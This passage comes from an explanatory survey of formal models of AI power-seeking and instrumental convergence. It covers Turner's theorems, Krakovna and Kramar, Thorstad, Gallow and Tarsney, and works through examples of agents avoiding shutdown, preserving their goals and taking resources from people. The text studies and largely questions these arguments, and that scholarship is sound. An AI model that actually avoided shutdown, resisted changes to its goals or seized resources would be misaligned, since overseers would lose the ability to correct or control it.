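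This argument is broader than Gans's, but it has the same difficulty with uncertainty. An AI that recognises the danger may still accept it if the possible gain is large enough. Salib responds to the problem of rivals by citing work in algorithmic game theory to argue that AIs may find it easier than humans to cooperate in holding back. His argument also covers only self-improvement. An AI that people had already made strong enough to take what it wanted would need no successor, and Proposition 1 would apply to it directly.

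### Later models in which people respond

In Gans's model, humans own a fixed stock of resources, so a thief loses nothing by taking it all. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) instead considers an AI that is stronger than people, does not share their goals and wants what they produce. The AI can trade with people or steal from them, but even when it steals, it takes only part of what they make. People live above subsistence, and the AI doesn't have to look elsewhere for resources.

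A calculation, which is not from that paper, shows why an AI that could take everything people make might take only part of it. Suppose people make 10 units if they can keep everything, and proportionally less as the AI takes a larger share, *t*. They make 10(1 − *t*), of which the AI gets 10*t*(1 − *t*). It does best by taking half, which gives it 2.5 units and leaves people with 2.5. If it took everything, they would stop working and it would get nothing. As with the trade in telescopes and panels, this incentive protects people only as long as the AI couldn't get more by running their land and machines itself.

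*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models people and AI systems bargaining over one unit of resources. The AI makes people more productive, so they could be better off even with a smaller share. If it doubled what they got from each unit, half the resources would leave them as well off as before. But a more capable AI also gets more of what it wants from each unit, so it gives up more by leaving that unit with people. An AI with no concern for people shares resources only in exchange for what they provide. The model also allows for an AI that cares about people's welfare, and for one that would lose output if bargaining broke down. Either would give the AI a further reason to accept a smaller share, but Gans's first proposition includes neither.

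Shulman compared fighting with cooperating but treated people's offer as fixed. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) also models people's choice between trusting the AI and trying to shut it down before it can attack. If the AI expects to do at least as well by seizing control as by staying peaceful, the model has no stable peaceful outcome, because people who foresee a betrayal do better to act first. If the AI expects to do better by staying peaceful, both sides can safely leave each other alone. They may still fight, however, because each has reason to attack if it expects the other to. An AI that prefers peace therefore also needs people to believe that it does.

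## Turner and colleagues' theorems about keeping options open

The proofs about the regional model and Gans's economy each assume one agent with one goal, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to count goals and proved that, by that count, most goals favour keeping options open. Most later theorems about power-seeking build on this work, which concerns shutdown much more directly than resources. Its critics doubt that counting goals can predict the goals of any real system.

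### States, rewards and patience

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The environment is always in one of finitely many states. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the action and the current state together determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy, or strategy, assigns an action to every state.

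A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number at every step it spends there. In the theorems, these rewards represent the agent's final goal. Engineers also use "reward" for the score that a training algorithm uses to adjust a system, but maximizing that score may not be the trained system's goal.

The agent adds up its rewards but gives less weight to later ones. It multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.35 if it is ten steps away, and a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent. A policy is optimal if it earns the highest discounted total.

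In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent at a junction can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can't return to the junction afterward. Each room contains two places. The agent can stay in either place in the right-hand room, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one and has to leave the other after every visit. Shutdown is an ordinary state whose reward the agent keeps receiving forever.

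### The definition of power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s* they calculate it as

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

- *R* is a reward function, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*.
- *V*(*s*) is the optimal value of *s* under *R*, meaning the highest discounted total that any policy can earn from there.
- Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, since it has no control over that.
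- E takes the average over many reward functions, drawn from some chosen probability distribution.
- The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average per step. Without it, the result would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

In the shutdown state, the agent receives the same reward, *r*, at every step, so *V* is *r*/(1 − γ). Subtracting *r* leaves *r*γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor leaves *r*. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, *r* averages 1/2, so the power of being shut down is 1/2. An agent in the right-hand room can settle in the better of two places, and the higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. In the left-hand room, a very patient agent has a power of about 0.58, because it can collect the reward of one of the places only every other step.

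These figures depend on the distribution of reward functions. If it contained only functions that favour shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most power. Tarsney, who models agents with unknown goals, notes close parallels between his formal account of power and this one.

### Counting reward functions

Turner and colleagues avoid relying on one distribution over reward functions by considering every way of rearranging a reward function's rewards among states. They say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many rearrangements make the first action optimal as make the second optimal.

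Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the counting argument with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so survival is the better choice under most assignments.

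In simplified form, the two main results are these:

**Proposition 6.9.** Suppose two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't otherwise reach and can't leave. If the options in the first region include a copy of those in the second, then at every discount rate, for most reward functions, the first action leads to at least as much power and is at least as likely to be optimal.

Theorem 6.13 concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so that only where it settles matters. Suppose a larger set of end states contains a copy of a smaller set, and neither overlaps with the remaining end states. Then, for most reward functions, the agent settles in the larger set rather than the smaller one.

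An "end state" here can also be a cycle that the agent repeats forever. One set of options is a "copy" of another if the two match after relabeling the states. The right-hand room's options contain a copy of the left-hand room's, because the agent can do everything on the right that it could do on the left, and can also settle in the second place.

The proof pairs each reward function that makes going left optimal with one that makes going right optimal, by swapping the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms. Different reward functions have different partners, so those that favour the left can't outnumber those that favour the right.

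Shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave. If the agent could instead settle in at least two other states, Theorem 6.13 implies that patient agents tend to avoid shutdown.

The definition of power does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which two routes lead from a starting point, and the first can reach every end state that the second can, plus one more. With uniform random rewards, the first route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the second to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second is optimal twice as often because the first is a detour for most reward functions.

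### One shutdown state against nine others

In this illustration, which isn't from their paper, an agent can either shut down or continue and then settle in one of *k* other end states. The rewards of all *k* + 1 end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and the agent is so patient that rewards along the way don't matter.

The agent goes wherever the reward is highest. Each state is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best with probability 1/(*k* + 1), and continuing is optimal with probability

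*k*/(*k* + 1).

The chance that a state other than shutdown has the highest reward is 50% with one alternative to shutdown, 90% with nine and 99% with ninety-nine. Counting rearrangements also gives 90% for nine alternatives. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten different rewards to ten states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in exactly a tenth of them.

How often the agent avoids shutdown depends heavily on its patience. Suppose it has to pass through a corridor to reach the nine other states. If γ is close to 0, the agent cares only about the next step, so it compares the corridor's reward with that of shutdown and continues in only half the cases, however many states lie beyond the corridor.

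The 90% also depends on the rewards being independent. If the nine states always shared the same reward, there would in effect be two options, and the probability would drop to 50%.

### Resources are a conjecture

None of the ten states in this case involves energy, money or matter. The agent continues because it probably prefers one of the other nine states, and it may not need to take anything from anyone to get there. The regional model explicitly connected resources to the actions they make available, but the Markov model does so only if somebody builds that connection into the states.

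Extrapolating from their results, Turner and colleagues "conjecture" that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. They add that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

To derive the conjecture, one would have to include what the agent owns in the model's states and show that owning more lets it reach a larger set of end states. The model would also need other agents and a limited stock of resources, so that what one agent takes, another loses. One would then have to show that taking resources from others keeps more end states reachable than trading or gathering unclaimed resources does, and that the time spent taking them isn't a detour from the agent's goal.

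Suppose an agent has one crate of parts, from which it can build any of three machines, and its neighbour has another crate. With both crates, it could build any of nine other machines. If each machine is an end state with an independent random reward, a patient agent steals the neighbour's crate with probability 9/12, or 75%. Now suppose the agent could instead trade with the neighbour, who has useful designs, and so build any of twelve further machines. Of the 24 end states, 12 require trade and 9 require theft, so the agent trades 50% of the time and steals 37.5% of the time. Under the theorems, the most likely action changes from theft to trade only because the modeller added the states that require trade.

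Thorstad treats the missing derivation as a case of premise shifting. A proof that agents avoid shutdown would be a reply to the plan of switching off a machine already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that the machine would try to do that. He considers two ways of filling the gap and finds both incomplete.

One argument is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and must stop people from using their own resources to close off those options. Thorstad, following Gallow, replies that disempowering people might also remove options, since it leaves the agent with fewer agents to interact with. He adds that an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe to protect them.

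Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted to save the whales would have reason to seek it too, so the word alone doesn't imply harm. Whether seeking power harms people depends on the agent's goals and on what it takes to achieve them, and the definition doesn't specify either.

### Agents that do not find the best policy

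Optimal policies are rare in practice. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have the reader choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second kind of power, based on the best policy the agent knows, which an agent can gain just by learning. Their example has five end states, two of which the agent can reach only by picking one particular action out of an astronomical number. With uniform random rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a power of 1/2. Once it has found the other three states, its power is 3/4, and if it knew all five, its power would be 5/6.

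Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent maximises anything. They consider any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a reward function or a number on a dial. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the settings can turn every choice from the first set into a choice from the second. If there are *n* such rearrangements and no two produce the same result, at least *n* times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

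In the case with ten end states, an agent that always picks the state with the highest reward is retargetable from shutdown to the other nine, because shutdown's reward can be swapped with any of theirs. So *n* is 9, and the agent continues under 90% of rearrangements. The same is true of an agent that always picks the state with the lowest reward. An agent that picks a state at random also continues 90% of the time. An agent that always shuts down, whatever its settings, is not retargetable.

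The wider result therefore covers more systems but is less closely connected to the idea of instrumental goals. The agent that chooses at random avoids shutdown because there are nine ways to continue and one way to stop, not because staying active is useful to it.

The effect of the settings also depends on whether they apply to actions or to final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has five moves to choose from. Suppose that the player dies unless it starts by climbing down. A procedure that assigns a reward to each move and picks the move with the highest reward will choose one of the other four, and die, under 80% of rearrangements of the rewards. A procedure that assigns rewards to final outcomes tends to climb down, because a player that survives can reach far more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability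 over actions less worrying than over outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. DQN, a well-known 2015 algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of the game, so changing the reward could not make it go elsewhere. An algorithm that explored more could stay for the key in the first room when keys were worth more than swords, and leave for a sword when the designers swapped the two values. They infer from this that sufficiently advanced training would tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. They label part of this reasoning as speculation, in particular the claims that trained agents will pursue goals they represent internally and that different rewards will produce different internal goals.

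### Goals that fit the training

Designers don't choose reward functions at random, and training favours some goals over others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by considering only goals under which everything the agent does in training is optimal. They call these the training-compatible goal set.

Their example is the game CoinRun, in which researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Two kinds of goal fit that training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

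Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent that meets a new situation where it can shut down or continue. They assume that none of the states it can reach from there, including shutdown, occurred in training, so training places no limits on how the agent values them. Swapping the reward of shutdown with that of another new state therefore produces a goal that still fits the training. If the agent is sufficiently patient and could keep returning to any of *n* states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown. For nine states that is again 90%.

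In this version the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, whereas Turner and colleagues let it collect the reward forever. This makes shutdown much less attractive. Suppose the only alternative is a state where the agent can stay forever, and γ = 0.9. Staying is then worth ten times that state's reward, so the agent shuts down only if the shutdown reward is more than ten times as large. If the rewards are independent and uniform, the chance of this is 5%, compared with 50% under Turner and colleagues' rule. The figure of *n*/(*n* + 1) is therefore a lower limit on the chance that the agent avoids shutdown here, and part of its reluctance to shut down comes from the modelling choice to count the shutdown reward only once.

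Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. The most important assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely. CoinRun doesn't fit this assumption well. The agent learned something its designers didn't intend, but it carried over a simple rule, "go to the end", from the old levels to the new ones rather than valuing the new states at random. If trained agents usually generalise by such rules, their behaviour near an off switch depends on the rule they learned, and a designer who included shutdown in training would have some influence over it. The theorem doesn't cover agents trained this way, because it requires shutdown to be new to the agent.

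### From a count to a probability

Thorstad objects that the count doesn't describe how an agent will behave, because an agent maximises its own values, not rearrangements of them. If an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut down, even though most rearrangements of those numbers would make it carry on. He calls this the motivational inertness of the rearrangements.

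The count could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with one of the rearranged goals. Thorstad doubts this. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think he could easily have had these values the other way round. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values, but he is no more likely to commit one than before.

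Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They say that in using "most" they count every rearrangement equally, although some may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about designers and training, and the theorems offer no evidence for it.

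The old lady is a slightly unfair comparison, because people know much more about how upbringing shapes human values than about how training shapes a machine's goals. This ignorance about training is a reason not to be confident that the machine will have good values, but not a reason to treat all rearrangements as equally likely.

Turner's views have changed considerably. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Agents with badly specified objectives, he wrote, would compete with people for limited resources. He thought that unless the field changed course, there was about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

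Yet in a footnote to their paper from the same year, Turner and Tadepalli warn that a trained agent need not pursue the reward that trained it. Rewards adjust the network during training, but they don't ensure that it will seek reward in new situations. Turner had earlier defended the study of optimal policies against a critic who called it misguided. He later said the critic had been right and that ignoring him had made Turner's own work much less useful. He still finds the theorems interesting when applied to goals that a system represents internally and uses to plan, rather than to the reward function its designers wrote.

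By March 2024, Turner was criticizing counting arguments himself. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) disputes prominent counting arguments for the claim that trained systems will turn out to be deceptive. He wrote that AI alignment research is partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas" and worried that policy proposals were relying on unsound arguments. He saw no good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity's existence without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. He still worried, among other things, that people would turn such models into agents and give them large projects.

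The arguments about deception are based on counts of possible goals rather than rearranged rewards, but they also rely on an inference from the number of goals of some kind to the chance that training will produce one. Applying the power-seeking theorems to a trained system would require evidence that the system plans towards a goal of its own, and evidence about which goals its training makes likely.

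### Dreamland

Even someone who accepts that the count gives a probability has to decide what to count. Thorstad illustrates the difficulty with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state the agent carries out some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, and nothing that happens there affects the outside world.

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, but the numbers are easier to compare if we add Dreamland to the earlier case instead. Ninety Dreamland states, the shutdown state and the nine others make 100 end states. If their rewards are independent, the agent's favourite end state has a 90% chance of being in Dreamland. Only 9% of agents settle in one of the nine other states, down from 90% in the earlier case, and 1% shut down.

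If defenders of the theorems accept this result, they must also accept that designers could make most agents harmless by building a large enough Dreamland and teaching the agents about it. A Dreamland of 9,990 states would attract 99.9% of them. The defenders could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but he argues that it abandons the counting argument, because if a huge network is no more attractive than a single shutdown state, the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't explain why agents avoid it.

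The second answer is better, and Turner and Tadepalli's paper offers a way to develop it. In part of their discussion of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the reward depends on the items the player holds at the end, such as keys and swords, rather than on each possible screen. Screens that show the same items have the same reward, so a thousand of them count no more than one. An agent that wants to make paperclips would likewise give every Dreamland state the same reward, because none of them contains paperclips. On this view, one should count only the differences that matter to the agent.

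The result therefore depends on how one groups the states. In the following table, each group has an independent random reward and the agent is patient.

| How the states are grouped | Shuts down | Enters Dreamland | Settles elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 states separate | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| Dreamland as one outcome | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| Dreamland and shutdown as the same outcome | 10% for the two together | | 90% |
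| Dreamland as one outcome, and the nine others as one | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The third row gives the original 90% again. This way of counting is reasonable if the agent cares about the outside world and can affect it in nine ways that matter to it. If the agent could tell the nine states apart but didn't care about the differences, the last row would be right, and only a third of such agents would settle outside.

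Counting by features therefore answers Dreamland, but it gives up the theorems' main attraction, which was that they seemed to derive a tendency from the structure of the environment with almost no assumptions about what the agent wants. If the right way to count depends on which differences the agent cares about, one has to know something about its goals before counting. For a trained system, that means finding out which features of the world its goals depend on, and whether those features vary more when the system stays active than when it is off.

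## Gallow's and Tarsney's models of agents with unknown goals

The theorems about keeping options open count reward functions, and the count depends on how one groups the states. Two philosophers have since asked what an observer could predict about an agent without knowing anything about its goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) finds three slight tendencies but no general tendency to acquire resources or power. Tarsney, responding in 2025, thinks that power is useful for almost any goal, but that in many choices an observer can't tell which option gives the agent more of it. Their models differ mainly in whether an agent might care about how it reaches an outcome as well as about the outcome itself.

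### Drawing a goal at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose final goals nobody knows. Sia might want to calculate digits of π or to put the Nike symbol on the moon. Gallow asks what would follow if Sia's goals were random. He assumes this only for the sake of argument, because he doubts that an intelligent machine must want anything and suspects that training a machine for a task would make it more likely to want to do that task.

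In his model, a "world" is a complete way that things could turn out, including everything Sia does. A utility function gives each world a number, and Gallow draws these numbers at random under four conditions:

- Each number comes from a continuous distribution, so exact ties have probability zero.
- The average is the same for every world.
- Each distribution is symmetric around that average, so a number 3 above it is as likely as a number 3 below it.
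- The numbers are independent, so learning how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes another.

The conditions are meant to be consistent with the orthogonality thesis. If an agent's goals can't be inferred from its intelligence, the draw shouldn't favour some goals over others.

Gallow then describes a choice and asks how likely Sia is to select each option. A means counts as convergent if Sia selects it from *n* options with a probability above 1/*n*. This is a low bar, since a probability of 26% is enough when there are four options.

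The test concerns what Sia would pursue, which may differ from what would be useful to it. Some people have suggested to Gallow that the difference would be small for a superintelligence, because getting wealth and technology would have much smaller drawbacks for it. He replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so the suggestion already assumes something about Sia's goals. His reply is only partly convincing. A more efficient machine uses less time and energy for the same task whatever its goals, although its goals determine how much it minds using that time and energy.

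### Choosing once

Gallow proves in Proposition 3 that if Sia faces a single decision, it is as likely to prefer any act *A* to any other act *B* as to prefer *B* to *A*. One can see this by reflecting any goal's numbers around their average, so that with an average of 5, a world worth 7 becomes worth 3. The reflected goal is exactly as likely as the original, because the draws are symmetric and independent, and it reverses Sia's preference between every pair of acts.

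In a single decision, therefore, no act has more than a 50% chance of being the best, because it must beat every rival and has only an even chance against any one of them. Gallow also proves that each of *n* acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, so with three options Sia selects each at least 25% of the time.

Between these limits, some acts are more likely than others. Suppose that act *A* leads to one world for certain, *B* has an even chance of leading to either of two other worlds, and *C* has an even chance of leading to either of two more. Each world's utility is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected utility of *A* is a single draw. The expected utility of *B* is the average of two draws, and since a high draw often offsets a low one, its standard deviation is only √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71.

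The wider spread makes *A* more likely to rank first. Sia selects *A* about 36.6% of the time and *B* and *C* about 31.7% each. It also ranks *A* last 36.6% of the time, but this doesn't affect its choice, because Sia acts only on what it ranks first. If *B* and *C* each spread their chances evenly over 100 worlds, Sia would select *A* about 48% of the time, close to the upper limit.

Gallow calls this a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probabilities of the worlds it could lead to, adding the squares and taking the square root. The result is 1 for *A* and 0.71 for *B*. His Proposition 4 is that when the draws are normal, the probability that Sia selects an act rises with this number.

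A world includes what Sia did, so *A* and *B* can't lead to the same world. Gallow wants to allow for agents that like surprises. If Sia cared only about results, and could get either result of a coin toss for certain, it would never strictly prefer to toss the coin. His more serious example is an agent that calculates π and has to decide whether to stop and use humanity's atoms for something else. A model that ignored the act itself would rule out in advance a preference for not interrupting the calculation.

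### Choosing step by step

Bostrom and Omohundro were mostly concerned with agents that improve their position now so they can do more later, so a model of the thesis needs to include a sequence of decisions. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make such decisions. A resolute agent picks the best strategy at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent works backwards, predicting what it will want to do at each later step and treating that as fixed.

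Gallow gives an example in which sophisticated and resolute agents act differently. Someone has studied Sia's program and perfectly predicted whether it will hand over one paperclip. If the prediction was yes, Sia has already received 100 paperclips. Sia can now pay 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. A sophisticated Sia foresees that once it knew the prediction, it would see no point in handing over a paperclip, so the prediction would have been no and it would have nothing. If it chooses whichever act would be the best news, it therefore pays the 90, hands over one more and finishes with 9. A resolute Sia learns the prediction, hands over one paperclip anyway and finishes with 99.

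When nobody has predicted Sia's behaviour and its goals don't change, both methods lead to the same path. Suppose that Sia can take a different prize on each of five days, and that taking one ends the game. Sia then has five strategies, each leading to a different world. If the worlds' utilities come from the same distribution, the calculation is the same as for shutdown and its alternatives. Four of the five strategies begin by waiting, so Sia has an 80% probability of waiting on the first day, which is the bias towards having more choices later.

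A similar calculation produces the bias towards keeping one's present goals. Suppose Sia can keep its goals and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new goals that will certainly make it choose *a*. Three worlds are possible: keeping its goals and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. Sia's present goals are equally likely to rank each world first, so it keeps its goals two times out of three. If Sia cared only about whether it got *a* or *b*, it would prefer to keep its goals whenever it liked *b* better and would otherwise be indifferent. If it settled ties by tossing a coin, it would keep its goals 75% of the time.

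The two biases have the same cause. When Sia adopts goals that will make it choose *a*, it gives up the choice of *b*, much as it gives up the remaining prizes when it takes the first one.

The bias has exceptions. Suppose Sia wants to press a certain button as often as possible, but each press makes it want to press a different button instead. Sia can keep its original goal only by never pressing the button. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further and argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. The calculation above assumes that Sia evaluates a change to its goals by the goals it has before the change.

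### Why these biases are not a drive to take resources

None of the three biases is specifically about resources, so they favour acquiring resources only where doing so leaves less to chance or opens up more choices. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. The effects of new technology are hard to foresee, and an agent that makes itself more intelligent can't easily predict what it will decide afterwards. The first bias may therefore count slightly against Sia improving its technology or its own intelligence.

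The third bias looks more promising for Bostrom's thesis, because an agent must be alive to make choices and presumably has many if it is rich. Gallow's counterexample is a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with Sia alive, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. More strategies begin by playing than by taking the safe option, so Sia is biased towards playing.

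If the game lasts at most two rounds and utilities are drawn from a normal distribution, Sia plays the first round about 64% of the time. Worlds in which Sia dies get random utilities like any others, so Sia is as likely to prefer such a world to one in which it lives as the reverse. This is a strange way to model a machine with a specific task. Minsky's theorem-proving machine, for example, would assign low utility to nearly every world in which it dies early, because nearly all of them lack a proof.

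Gallow also considers whether the biases would lead Sia to eliminate humanity. A world without people might be more predictable, but it might also offer fewer choices, and a plan to get rid of people could leave a lot to chance because it would depend on how they responded. He adds that a bias towards an act doesn't make the act likely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either.

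Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains grains of truth but is "mostly false", and that predicting what a superintelligence would do requires evidence about the goals AI systems are likely to have. His result is weaker than this conclusion suggests. He assigns probabilities to goals but knows of no natural way to assign them to the decisions Sia might face, so he can show that some decisions give an agent with random goals no reason to acquire resources, but not how common those decisions are. Tarsney reads the argument as mainly finding a lack of support for convergence on power, without claiming to refute it.

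### The reply that the model leaves out technology

Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023) online for comment before publication. One commenter objected that none of the paper's models contained anything like technology or resources, so it could hardly show that agents wouldn't seek them. The commenter proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, which an agent edits over a million steps. The agent could use some steps to develop technology that makes its later edits larger, or to acquire resources that give it more control. The commenter expected the vast majority of random goals to favour doing this early on.

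Gallow answered that he had wanted to prove things about every decision, not about one particular model. His result covers the commenter's world too, so Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two strategies there. He added that more strategies in that world might begin with improving technology, which would bias Sia towards it, but those strategies might also be less predictable, which would bias Sia against it. He did not know which bias would be stronger.

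The commenter replied that comparing whole strategies doesn't settle which first step is most likely. Any two strategies could be equally likely to beat each other even if almost all of the best ones began with better technology. This is correct. In the game with five prizes, each pair of strategies is evenly matched, yet Sia waits 80% of the time. The commenter also suggested removing both of Gallow's biases by making the world fully predictable and giving the agent the same number of actions whether or not it improves its technology.

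However, without those biases, a richer world isn't enough to restore convergence. Suppose that Sia stands at position 0 on a line and has three steps. At each step it can move one metre left or right. It can also use the first step to build an engine, after which each move is ten metres. Whatever Sia does first, it has four ways to continue, so 4 of the 12 strategies begin with the engine. The probability that Sia builds it depends on how the random goals work:

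| What Sia cares about | Probability of building the engine |
|---|---|
| Everything it does, with an independent utility for each strategy | 33% |
| Only its final position, with an independent utility for each position | 43% |
| Getting as far as possible in one direction | 100% |

The first row follows Gallow's conditions, and Sia builds the engine no more often than it would by chance. In the second row, Sia can reach four positions without the engine and three with it, so it builds the engine three times in seven. The engine's greater range matters in itself only in the last row, because there the utilities of different positions are related.

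The commenter's proposal included such a relation by drawing the goals from a Gaussian process, a kind of random function that typically gives similar inputs similar values. Other commenters on *Instrumental Convergence?* thought independence was the least realistic of the conditions, since worlds share features, much as the states of Dreamland do. Independence keeps the draw neutral between goals, but it also makes nearly every goal an arbitrary list of likes and dislikes. Technology is less useful to an agent with such a list than to one that wants more of something.

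### Tarsney's lotteries

Tarsney wants to keep what is right in the idea of convergence without assuming regions, rewards or any particular environment. His agent moves through a decision tree to one of a finite number of final outcomes, with at least three possible. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and he calls this list of probabilities a lottery. The agent can also choose between strategies at random. An option's power depends on which lotteries are available to the agent if it takes that option.

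Tarsney's agent has a utility function over final outcomes only, so it doesn't care which path led there. He draws this function from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, the distribution must not rule out any range of utility functions in advance, and an agent drawn from it must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others. He calls an agent with such a utility function a random agent, and assumes it tosses a coin when two options are equally good. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't require the utilities to be independent.

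He proposes four ways in which an option *A* can give more power than an option *B*:

| Relation | *A* gives more power than *B* if | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | *A* offers every lottery that *B* offers, and at least one more | More likely to choose *A* |
| Interiority | All of *B*'s lotteries lie strictly inside *A*'s set, with room to move in every direction | Chooses *A* with probability 1 |
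| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after swapping the labels of some outcomes | At least as likely to choose *A* |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after swapping the labels of some outcomes | More likely to choose *A* |

The first two rows contain the main results of his first two propositions.

**Proposition 1.** Under inclusion, a random agent is more likely to choose *A* than *B*, but it isn't certain to choose *A*.

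**Proposition 2.** Under interiority, a random agent chooses *A* with probability 1.

As an example that isn't from his paper, suppose a town will turn an empty plot into a library, a clinic or a park. An agent without money can campaign for one option and raise that option's probability to 50%, leaving 25% for each of the others. With money, it could raise its favourite to 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. If the agent gives the library a utility of 1, the clinic 0.5 and the park 0, its highest expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 without money and 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 with it.

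As with Omohundro's unused resources, a larger set of lotteries can't be worse for such an agent, because the best lottery in the smaller set is still available. To show that the agent is strictly more likely to choose *A* under inclusion, Tarsney takes a lottery that only *A* offers. Some utility function ranks that lottery above everything *B* offers, as does every utility function close enough to it, and the agent has some chance of having one of these. No agent strictly prefers *B*, and coin tosses divide the ties equally, so the agent is more likely to choose *A* than *B*.

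Interiority guarantees a strict improvement because *A* offers a lottery that differs from the agent's favorite in *B* by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The money in the town has this effect because it helps equally with all three buildings. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the buildings therefore takes the money.

Agents will also take risks for power of this kind. Suppose a failed attempt to get the money would make the park certain, an outcome worth 0 to the agent. An attempt that fails with probability *p* is then worth 0.85(1 − *p*), so the agent tries whenever *p* is below about 26%.

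Gallow had objected that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power is an ability to pursue one's goals that has no drawbacks, it is useful, but so are birthday candles that have no drawbacks, and nobody concludes that a superintelligence will collect candles. Tarsney accepts that his first two propositions are elementary, but replies that they show an agent may give something up or take risks for power, and that they support some of the more specific goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that stays alive can usually bring about, by doing nothing, what would have happened without it, so its set of lotteries is at least as large as if it hadn't survived. Free information also leaves the set at least as large, because the agent can always ignore it.

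### The idealisation behind all-purpose resources

Money, energy and computing power would fit Proposition 2 if they made an agent better at pursuing any goal whatever. Tarsney warns that this involves "quite a bit of idealization", and considers the support for resources a bit weaker than the support for survival or information.

Suppose the agent in the town example may spend the money only on promoting the library. Its set of lotteries still grows, but in only one direction. An agent that likes the library least gains nothing, so Proposition 1 applies but Proposition 2 doesn't. Now suppose the agent also has to miss the campaign for the park to collect the money. It loses some lotteries and gains others, so neither the old set nor the new one contains the other, and neither proposition applies. Tarsney points out that most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind.

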